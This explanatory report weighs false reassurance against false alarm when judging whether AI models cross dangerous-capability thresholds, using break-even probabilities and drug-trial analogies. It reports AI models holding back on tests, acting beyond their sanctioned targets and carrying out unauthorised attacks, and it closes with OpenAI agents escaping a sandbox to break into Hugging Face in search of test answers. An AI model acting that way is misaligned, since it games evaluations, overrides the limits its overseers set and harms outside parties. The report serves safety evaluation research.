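# False reassurance and false alarm in decisions on AI capability thresholds: how to weigh the two errors

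## Capability thresholds and the two ways an assessment can be wrong

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as blocking certain requests, restricting who may use it, or protecting it from theft. Developers test a new model, judge whether it has reached the threshold, and add safeguards if it has. They may wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold, which is false reassurance, or that it has reached the threshold, which is a false alarm.

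Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability to required protections and committed the company to pausing development if it could not put those protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies against an "if-then" standard, which requires a matching level of protection to be in place if a measure of risk reaches its threshold. The policies often leave the "if" vague. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds use words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

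A threshold could also be based on compute or risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure early but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In principle that is the ideal trigger, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so Koessler et al. recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Capability is therefore a stand-in for risk, and a model can have a dangerous capability without any harm following.

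### From a test to a safeguard

A model reaches the first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The threshold is based on uplift, the ability a person gains from the model beyond what other available tools give. For models at this level, Anthropic plans classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, a standing search for jailbreaks (tricks that get around the safeguards), and security against theft.

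The system card, or release report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 shows how a company gets from a test to those safeguards. Testers gave the model tasks, and graders, who can be people or programs, judged whether its answers showed the capability. Experts in biology and chemistry worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is reserved for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

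Based on these and other scores, Anthropic judged that the model "may cross" the first threshold, treated it as having the capability, and applied the matching safeguards. Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next.

No formula converts the scores into the finding. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss emerging risks or be too conservative, which would lead to false reassurance or false alarm. This flexibility makes findings harder for outsiders to check. In November 2026 the company found that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached a second, higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the finding but asked what number would have changed it. Graders in one exercise had estimated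 that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but outsiders had no cutoff to compare that estimate with.

### The four outcomes

People decide whether to apply safeguards to a model, usually without being sure whether it has the capability. The model may or may not have the capability, and it may or may not get safeguards, so there are four possible outcomes.

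| | Safeguards added | Safeguards not added |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability present** | Warranted protection | False reassurance |
| **Capability absent** | False alarm | Warranted clearance |

Statisticians would call the top row a true positive and a false negative, and the bottom row a false positive and a true negative. The table assumes that the developer adds safeguards if it concludes that the model has reached the threshold, and makes no changes otherwise.

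"Capability present" has to refer to the underlying model, before any safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Blocking a request in Fable changes what the user receives but not what the model is able to do. If safeguards counted as removing the capability, a correct finding that the model has it would be classed as a false alarm whenever the safeguards worked.

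Two rates describe how accurate an assessment is. Sensitivity is the share of capable models that it flags, and specificity is the share of models without the capability that it clears. Suppose 10 of 50 models have the capability. An assessment that flags 9 of those 10 and clears 36 of the other 40 has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 4 of its 13 flags are false. Now suppose that only 10 models in 1,000 have the capability. With the same two rates, the assessment produces 9 correct flags and 99 false ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from about 69% to about 8% because the capability is rarer, even though both rates are still 90%.

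Lowering the score at which an assessment flags a model catches more of the capable ones but risks flagging more of the others. The right score depends on how harmful each error is, because those harms determine a break-even probability that the model is capable, above which adding safeguards is the less harmful choice. For real models, the rates of both errors are hard to measure because few models come near any given threshold, and evaluators may never learn whether each one was capable.

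### Three levels of error

"The assessment was wrong" can mean that a grader misjudged one answer, that the assessment as a whole misjudged the model, or that the decision about safeguards proved wrong. People confuse these but shouldn't, because an error at one level often doesn't cause one at the next, and each level can go wrong by itself.

A single test can have grading errors in both directions. One of the tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic concedes that the program that scores the test may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never yield a working virus, and it plans to retire the test. The chemist's 0 is harder to interpret, because nobody can tell from the scores whether that expert misjudged the model, the other two did, or the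 model really was useless on one scenario and good on the others.

An assessment can misjudge a model even if every grade is correct. A model may refuse to answer questions that it could answer, so that a low score reflects reluctance where the testers wanted to measure ability. Anthropic met this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several scores from an earlier version without the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. Or the test may cover only part of what the threshold describes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank, sets two results side by side. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant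 difference to whether people completed the multistage work. A grader could mark every written protocol perfectly and the assessment would still overstate what those models let a novice do at the bench. (Newer models might well do better there.)

The same worry applies to the higher biology threshold, which concerns models that can stand in for scarce world-class specialists in developing new weapons. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests for that threshold with third parties and to run more evaluations with human participants. Better grading of the existing tests would not meet that request.

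A decision is wrong when the safeguards don't match the model's capability. Usually this happens because the assessment misjudged the model, but a misjudged model can still have adequate safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher biology threshold and still gave it wider safeguards than weaker models had. If that finding was mistaken, some of the needed protection is already in place. A developer can also correctly find that a model has reached a threshold and then install safeguards that don't work. Because a decision is judged here by the facts, a developer can reason well from the evidence it has and still make a wrong one.

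### How grading errors reach the decision, or don't

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the developer concludes that it has reached the capability threshold if the grader passes at least seven answers. Assume also that a model has the capability exactly when at least seven of its answers are correct, so any error in the conclusion comes from the grader.

Model A gives eight correct answers, three of which rely on a method the grader has never seen. The grader can't follow those three, takes them for mistakes and fails them. This harsh grading lowers the score to five and leads to false reassurance, as the developer clears a capable model.

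Model B gives five correct answers and five wrong ones. Three of the wrong answers are fluent and use the right vocabulary, but each contains a flaw that would show up only if somebody tried the procedure. The grader is impressed and passes them, so the model scores 8 and the developer restricts it even though it lacks the capability.

| Model | Truly correct | Correct but failed | Wrong but passed | Score | Outcome |
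|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | False reassurance |
| B | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | False alarm |
| C | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7 | Warranted protection |
| D | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Warranted protection |

The grader also makes mistakes on models C and D, but the developer reaches the same decision as it would have with perfect grading. Model C loses two points to grading errors, which lowers its score to the threshold but not below it. The grader makes four mistakes on model D, more than on any other model in the table, but they cancel out.

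The table is based on the formula score = *T* − *H* + *W*, where *T* is the number of truly correct answers, *H* is the number of correct answers that the grader fails, and *W* is the number of wrong answers that the grader passes. If *M* is the mark, the assessment misses a capable model when *H* − *W* is greater than *T* − *M*, and raises a false alarm about a model without the capability when *W* − *H* is at least *M* − *T*. Whether the decision is right therefore depends on the net grading error compared with the model's distance from the mark, so the grader's accuracy alone is a poor guide.

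In a real example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first virology task, just above the 0.80 mark, and a slightly harsher grader would have put it below. On a separate test of virology knowledge, it scored 0.58, so far above the expert average of 0.221 that a few misgraded answers could hardly matter. Even a lower score on the first task probably wouldn't have changed the decision, because other evidence supported the same finding. Anthropic was already treating earlier models as having this capability, and it judged Mythos 5.1 to be more capable in general.

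### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose that a model has the capability and the developer's safeguards stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. This is warranted protection by the definitions, because the model had the capability. But an outside observer sees no attack, just as after a false alarm, so a quiet year can't show which of the two it was. Even a visible intervention gives only partial evidence. CBS News, in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026), reported that the company had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. That is evidence that worrying use occurs and that a developer can interrupt it, but it doesn't show how much uplift the scientists would have gained.

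In the opposite case, a developer clears a capable model, releases it without the safeguards, and nobody misuses it. This is still false reassurance, and the developer was lucky. CSIS defines a dangerous capability by how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harm, which doesn't depend on whether anyone misuses the model. Because the definition does depend on the actor, a model that helps a well-equipped laboratory but does little for a novice may be below a threshold written for novices. If the laboratory then causes harm with the model, the assessment was correct, but the threshold was badly chosen or another one was missing.

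Some findings are about future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 2026 prospectus in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier the company had said its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. But this makes it unclear what would count as a false alarm. Read literally, the finding is true as long as Anthropic expects the doubling. It is more useful to treat the finding as a forecast, which would be false if the doubling never came, but which a weak result from today's model would not refute.

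Precautionary activation fits the definitions least well. A developer applies a threshold's safeguards while saying that it does not know whether the model has reached the threshold. If the model later turns out to lack the capability, the developer's actions place the case in the lower left cell of the table, and users faced the same restrictions as in any false alarm. But the developer never claimed that the model had the capability, so "needless safeguards" describes the case better than "false alarm". The developer can still have been at fault, for instance if the evidence was already good enough to clear the model, or if the danger was too unlikely to justify the restrictions.

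## How unequal costs set the level of evidence needed

If missing a capable model does a hundred times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, a developer should restrict many models that probably lack the capability. The developer can calculate the break-even probability from the ratio of the two harms.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, given all the evidence so far. Let *F* be the cost of false reassurance and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Both costs are measured relative to the correct decision in the same situation, so a correct decision has a cost of zero.

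If the developer leaves the safeguards off, it loses *F* when the model is capable, so the expected cost is *p* × *F*. If it adds them, it loses *A* when the model is not capable, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice if

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *A*.

Dividing both sides by *A*, and writing *R* for the cost ratio *F*/*A*, gives *pR* > 1 − *p*. Moving *p* to one side gives

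*p* > 1/(1 + *R*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, *p**. It is 50% if the two costs are equal, 10% if *R* is 9, and 1% if *R* is 99. It depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The cost of false reassurance, *F*, is easy to get wrong. Suppose an attack would do damage *D*, and safeguards that prevent it cost *T* whether or not the model needs them. If the model is capable of the attack, leaving the safeguards off loses *D* but saves *T*, so *F* is *D* − *T*. A false alarm costs *T*, so *p** is *T*/*D*. If the safeguards stop only half of the attacks, *p** doubles, because leaving them off gives up less protection. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the medical version of the rule in the same way, to treatments that sometimes fail.

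The chance that anybody misuses the model belongs in *D*, because *p* is the probability that the model has the capability, not the probability of an attack. If an attack would do 2,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, and one in twenty capable models without safeguards led to an attack, *R* would be about 100. Lowering *p* as well because attacks are rare would count that rarity twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) found this kind of double counting in medicine. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, so the clot is counted in both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated.

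### One test, two decisions

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a model has a 5% chance of having the capability. The developer's test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have the capability, and the test would flag 40 of them and clear 10. It would also flag 95 of the other 950 and clear 855.

A positive result therefore raises the probability to 40 in 135, or about 30%. A clean result lowers it to 10 in 865, or 1.16%.

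If *R* is 100, *p** is 0.99%, and the developer should add safeguards even after a clean result. The difference is small. In units of one false alarm, the expected cost is 1.16 if the developer leaves the safeguards off and 0.99 if it adds them. If *R* is 50, *p** is 1.96%, and the developer can leave them off. People who agree about every test result can therefore disagree about the safeguards if they use different values of *R*, and more discussion of the test won't settle that disagreement.

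After a positive result, the chance that the model has the capability is only 30%, but that is far above *p** at either cost ratio. A developer that waited to act until the chance was above 50% would be treating the two errors as equally bad.

Now suppose that a harsh grader cuts the sensitivity to 50%. The test then clears 25 of the 50 capable models, and the probability that a cleared model is capable rises to 25 in 880, or 2.8%. At an *R* of 50, that is high enough for the safeguards to be needed again. A harsh grader would probably raise fewer false alarms too, but even with none, the probability would be 2.6%, still high enough to need them. A developer that doesn't know about the harsh grading will see the same clean result and go on believing that the probability is 1.16%.

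### When a test can change the decision

Two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, introduced the rule to medicine with a model of whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. As Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the model, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *F* and *H* with *A* gives the rule for safeguards.

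*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing is worthwhile only between them. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, because even a positive result would not justify treating. Above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not justify withholding treatment.

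For the developer's test, ignoring the cost of running it, that range is 0.13% to 4.3% if *R* is 100, and 0.25% to 8.3% if *R* is 50. The starting estimate of 5% is above the first range and inside the second, so at an *R* of 100 the test result makes no difference to this decision. A developer that starts at 5% should follow the test's result for any cost ratio between about 2.4 and 85. With the harsh grader, the upper limit drops to 34.

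A developer above that limit can apply the safeguards anyway or look for stronger evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how strong the evidence must be. The strength of a clean result is its likelihood ratio, the chance of getting it from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one. A lower ratio is stronger evidence of safety. In the running example, the ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or 0.22. The formula requires a ratio no higher than 1/(*R* × prior odds). The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the limit is 0.38 if *R* is 50 and 0.19 if *R* is 100. Raising the test's sensitivity from 80% to 83% would meet the second limit. If *R* is 1,000, the sensitivity would have to be more than 98%.

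Kaur applies this to tests that send a model many prompts and count the harmful answers. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and initially considers it equally likely that the model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is one in 100, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer to justify release. It needs 9,204 if the rate is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. These figures hold only if the prompts are roughly independent, but developers of test suites often write many variations on a few templates, so the real requirement is higher.

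This is a particular problem for catastrophic risks, because *R* is high and the harmful behaviour may be rare. A dangerous model could easily get through a standard test suite without giving a harmful answer. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in a test of 520 prompts.

### Moving the pass mark

The developer can also make one error rarer and the other more common by changing the cutoff score at which the test flags a model. The table extends the running example to other cutoffs, assuming that scores for capable models and for other models follow bell curves with the same spread. Costs are for 1,000 models, with one false alarm as the unit, and counts are rounded to whole models.

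| Policy | Capable models missed | False alarms | Cost if *R* = 10 | Cost if *R* = 50 | Cost if *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on every model | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Much lower mark | 3 | 285 | 315 | 435 | 585 |
| Lower mark | 5 | 190 | 240 | 440 | 690 |
| Original mark | 10 | 95 | 195 | 595 | 1,095 |
| Higher mark | 18 | 38 | 218 | 938 | 1,838 |

The original mark is the best of these options if *R* is 10. If *R* is 100, it is worse than skipping the test and putting safeguards on every model, as the break-even rule implied. The test is still useful at that ratio if the developer lowers the mark. Fewer models then pass, but the developer can trust a clean result, because it leaves a probability of 5 in 765, or 0.65%, which is below the *p** of 0.99%.

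Moving the mark reduces one error only by increasing the other, because the scores of capable and incapable models overlap. A better test would reduce that overlap. One with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96% would miss 5 capable models and raise 38 false alarms, and its weighted total of errors would be lower than that of every policy in the table at all three ratios.

Grading errors can act like a change in the mark, or they can make the two groups of models harder to tell apart. A grader who takes two points off every model's score has in effect raised the mark by two points, and the developer can correct for this by lowering it by the same amount. Erratic grading is worse because it spreads out the scores of both groups and makes them overlap more, which moving the mark can't fix.

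Kaur points out that testers often report how often their attempts to provoke harmful behaviour succeed, but this doesn't show how well a method distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. A method that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones hardly distinguishes them. Five failures in a row by that method are weaker evidence of safety than one failure by a method that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. To measure sensitivity, testers need a reference model that they know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Outsiders need that figure to do the calculation in the running example. Even then, it could overstate the test's sensitivity, because a model that recognises a test and holds back would be harder to detect than the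 reference model.

### Fixing one error rate

A developer or regulator can also choose a pass mark without estimating the harm from each error. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that a test based on probability could establish whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. Under their method, the investigator sets a maximum rate for one error, say one in a hundred, and then chooses the test that makes the other error as rare as possible. If both hypotheses are fully specified, the best choice is a test based on the likelihood ratio, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma ("Neyman-Pearson lemma", *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*).

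A regulator could use this method by ruling that a test may miss no more than 10% of capable models. The developer would pick the mark that meets this limit with the fewest false alarms, which in the table is the one that misses 5 of 50 capable models. The developer would pick the same mark whether *R* was 10 or 1,000, and whether 5% or 50% of models were capable.

This method is attractive if nobody can agree on *R* or on the starting probability, but it limits only one error rate, and the other can take any value. In one example from *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), the method kept one error rate below its 25% limit while the other was well above 25%.

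Choosing a limit for the rate of one error still requires a judgement about how much harm each error would do. Neyman and Pearson recognised this, and recalled an old question about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They wrote that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals, and on current ethical views. In their view, mathematics could show how to control the two errors, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

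A limit on the share of capable models missed can be used to work out the cost ratio, *R*, that would justify it. In the bell-curve model behind the table, missing 10% of capable models is optimal at an *R* of about 30 if 5% of models are capable, but at an *R* of about 1.6 if half are. If a regulator kept the same limit for years while more models became capable, the cost ratio implied by that limit would fall without the regulator deciding to change it.

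### Drug trials

Researchers have calculated the optimum for drug regulation and compared it with a fixed limit. In US trials the usual limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 2.5%, whatever the disease, and the usual chance of approving an effective one is around 80%. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these figures came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

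They measured costs in health rather than money, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. The cost of rejecting an effective drug was the severity of the disease, calculated as deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The cost of approving an ineffective drug was the harm from medical treatment in general, which was 0.07. They also counted costs during the trial, because an ineffective drug can hurt participants and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everybody else. They assumed a 50% chance that the drug works, then calculated the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost for 25 of the leading causes of death.

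| Disease | Severity | Optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.15 | 4.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives an optimal significance threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By that standard, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

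The break-even rule explains the pattern. For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug is about ten times as harmful as wrongly approving one (0.71 against 0.07), so approval is better once the drug has a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug is only about 0.7 times as harmful as wrongly approving one, so the drug needs a 58% chance. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that the standard limit, combined with a 90% chance of approving an effective drug, would be optimal for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

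The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Raising the drug's assumed chance of working from 50% to 60% raises the optimal error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. The calculation also sets the cost of rejecting an effective drug at the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would cure it. A drug that removed a fifth of the burden of pancreatic cancer would have a cost ratio of about 2, like colorectal cancer, and its optimal error rate would probably be much closer to 4.3% than to 27.9%. That would still be above the standard limit, but not dramatically.

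Bayesian methods combine a starting probability with the results of a trial. Critics of these methods tend to call the starting probability subjective. Draft guidance on Bayesian methods from the FDA, the US drug regulator, treats it as information from before the study. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes this framing.

### What the rule takes for granted

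The break-even rule assumes that the costs of both errors are known. Drug researchers had national statistics on death and disability, but nothing similar exists for AI-enabled attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes thresholds based on expected harm, but for biological risks it still lacks expert estimates of how much an AI model helps at each stage of an attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain estimates, and adds that numbers are useful only if tied to decisions such as restricting a release.

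If the costs are unknown, *p** is unknown too, but the developer may not need an exact value. In the running example it only has to judge whether *R* is above or below 85. It can also calculate the decision for several cost ratios, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does when it uses the same formula to help decide whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order. The ratios there range from 0.1 to 9, so the break-even probability ranges from 91% to 10%. A range that wide may not settle the decision. The probability *p* can be just as uncertain as the costs, and a precise *p** doesn't help much if *p* could be on either side of it.

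People can also disagree about whose costs to count. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary on the drug study, argues that a regulator suffers more from approving a bad drug, whose victims appear in newspapers, than from rejecting a good one, whose victims nobody can identify. A regulator or company that puts its own costs into the formula will get the level of evidence that is best for itself, which may not be best for the public.

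The rule also treats the decision as a single, final one. In practice, developers test one model after another, and false reassurance about one may last only until they test the next. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long such an error lasts. Danger rises by one unit per step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and tests detect each level of danger at a given rate. The chance that tests have still missed the crossing shrinks exponentially as danger rises further above the threshold, at a speed that depends on the detection rate there.

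With steady testing across the whole scale, evaluators detect the crossing half a step late on average. With a quarter of that detection rate, they are one and a half steps late and have a just under 10% chance of never detecting it. If testing nearly stops above level 6, the chance of never detecting it is about 10% at the higher detection rate and 40% at the lower one. Bova and colleagues left false positives out of their model to keep it tractable, so the model can help estimate how long false reassurance would last, but not how many false alarms would be acceptable in exchange for shortening it.

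Repeated decisions change the costs of both errors. A developer that can add safeguards as soon as it discovers a mistake has a lower cost of false reassurance (*F*) than one whose model has been stolen or published, so it should require a higher probability that the model has the capability before restricting it. False alarms also accumulate. If a test has a specificity of 90% and its errors are independent, testing ten models that lack the capability has a 65% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

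The break-even calculation also assumes that the developer has only two options. If it could also add partial safeguards or wait for more evidence, there would be two or more break-even points instead of one, and a developer that used *p** alone would sometimes choose an extreme when a middle course had a lower expected loss. Neyman and Pearson allowed an investigator to remain in doubt, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* uses that option to limit both error rates among the cases that get a definite answer.

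Finally, the rule assumes that costs don't depend on past alarms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" as well as burdening companies. If a false alarm makes people less willing to act on the next warning, its cost is higher than that of the restrictions alone. If this doubled the cost of a false alarm in the running example, *R* would fall from 100 to 50, and the developer should release the model without the extra safeguards after a clean result, instead of restricting it as before.

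## The cost of missing a dangerous capability

When a developer mistakenly clears a model that has a dangerous capability, often no harm results. Somebody has to misuse the model, or the model has to do damage by itself, and safeguards would have prevented only part of that damage. The harm from false reassurance is therefore the expected damage that safeguards would have prevented, and most of the estimates behind it are rough.

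### What the cost consists of

Suppose that a capable model without extra safeguards would cause *m* serious incidents a year on average, and that each would do damage *D*. Safeguards would have prevented a share *s* of the damage, and *t* years go by before the developer notices the mistake and adds them. The avoidable loss is then

*m* × *D* × *s* × *t*.

As before, *F* is this loss minus the cost of the safeguards, and *p** is the cost of the safeguards divided by the loss.

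The number of people who want to cause harm is a poor guide to *m*. CSIS compares an attacker to a person on a ladder whose rungs are the expertise, money, materials and access the attacker already has. A model may add rungs, but it makes an attack feasible only if the ladder then reaches high enough. Cyberattacks happen entirely online, so a model can supply nearly every missing rung, whereas somebody who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory.

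Incidents can also come from the model itself, and estimates of this risk depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, got a different result. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, with its classifiers off, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did in simulated cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that relied on the first test would put this part of *m* near zero for Astra, while one that relied on the second would put it higher for Astra than for Sol.

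California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Those figures are minimums, and the harm from missing a dangerous capability has no obvious upper limit.

A refusal rate is different from *s* because an attacker can try again. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker facing Astra's refusal rate would have about even odds of getting through within eight attempts. Monitoring and account bans help because they can stop the attacker before the eighth attempt. The attacker may also switch to another model, in which case the first model's safeguards have prevented little.

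### A worked example

The table describes an imaginary model with strong hacking abilities. Each row moves one factor from its low value to its high value and keeps the others at their middle values. When all the factors are at their middle values, the avoidable loss is $30 million. If a false alarm costs $3 million, *R* is then 9 and *p** is 10%.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Avoidable loss | Break-even probability |
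|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents a year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 | $3 million to $300 million | 100% to 1% |
| Damage per incident | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $3 million to $3 billion | 100% to 0.1% |
| Share prevented | 30% | 60% | 90% | $15 million to $45 million | 20% to 6.7% |
| Time until noticed | 2 weeks | 3 months | 1 year | $4.6 million to $120 million | 65% to 2.5% |

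Damage per incident changes the result most, by a factor of 1,000. At its low value, the safeguards only break even if the model is certain to have the capability. At its high value, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to justify them. Doubling any of the four factors doubles the loss, so damage has the largest effect only because its range is the widest. These ranges are invented, but the order is probably right for real models too, because a developer can measure how its safeguards perform and decide how often to retest, while nobody has much data on AI-enabled catastrophes.

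A middle value for damage can also mislead, because *D* should be an average and rare disasters can dominate an average. Suppose that 90% of incidents cost $1 billion, 9% cost $10 billion and 1% cost $1 trillion. The average is $11.8 billion, and 85% of it comes from the $1 trillion incidents. If there were one incident of any size every 50 years, a $1 trillion incident would occur once every 5,000 years on average.

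Time works differently from the other factors, because a false alarm also lasts until somebody notices it. If both errors did harm every day and lasted equally long, *t* would drop out of *p**. False reassurance probably lasts longer, because it can go unnoticed until something goes wrong, whereas users who run into needless restrictions complain straight away.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

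A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change its safeguards after launch. Anthropic set up Claude Fable 5 to block almost all biology queries at first, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August 2026 the company narrowed the blocking, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology queries went to a weaker model. It could also have tightened the safeguards, which would have limited further harm but not taken back answers the model had already given.

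Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. A thief who steals the weights can do the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test for misuse is convincing only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Attackers who have the weights are in essentially the same position as the evaluators. Publication therefore makes a mistake last longer and makes it more likely that somebody will find what the evaluators missed.

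Developers of open models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found the filtering effective and selective, but further training by a user might undo its effect.

In the worked example, suppose that publishing the model's weights makes the danger last three years instead of three months. The avoidable loss rises to $360 million, and if the cost of a false alarm stays the same, *p** falls from 10% to 0.8%. That cost would probably be higher, since the safeguard would now be to withhold the weights. With these thresholds, a developer that thinks there is a 5% chance of the capability could host the model without extra safeguards but should not publish the weights.

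Other companies' open models limit how much a hosted model's safeguards can achieve. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap persists, safeguards on a hosted model mainly delay attackers by about half a year, after which they can use an open model instead. This limits the harm from clearing a hosted model by mistake. But AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability. The limit also doesn't apply to the developer that publishes the first open model with the capability, because that release ends the delay.

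### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

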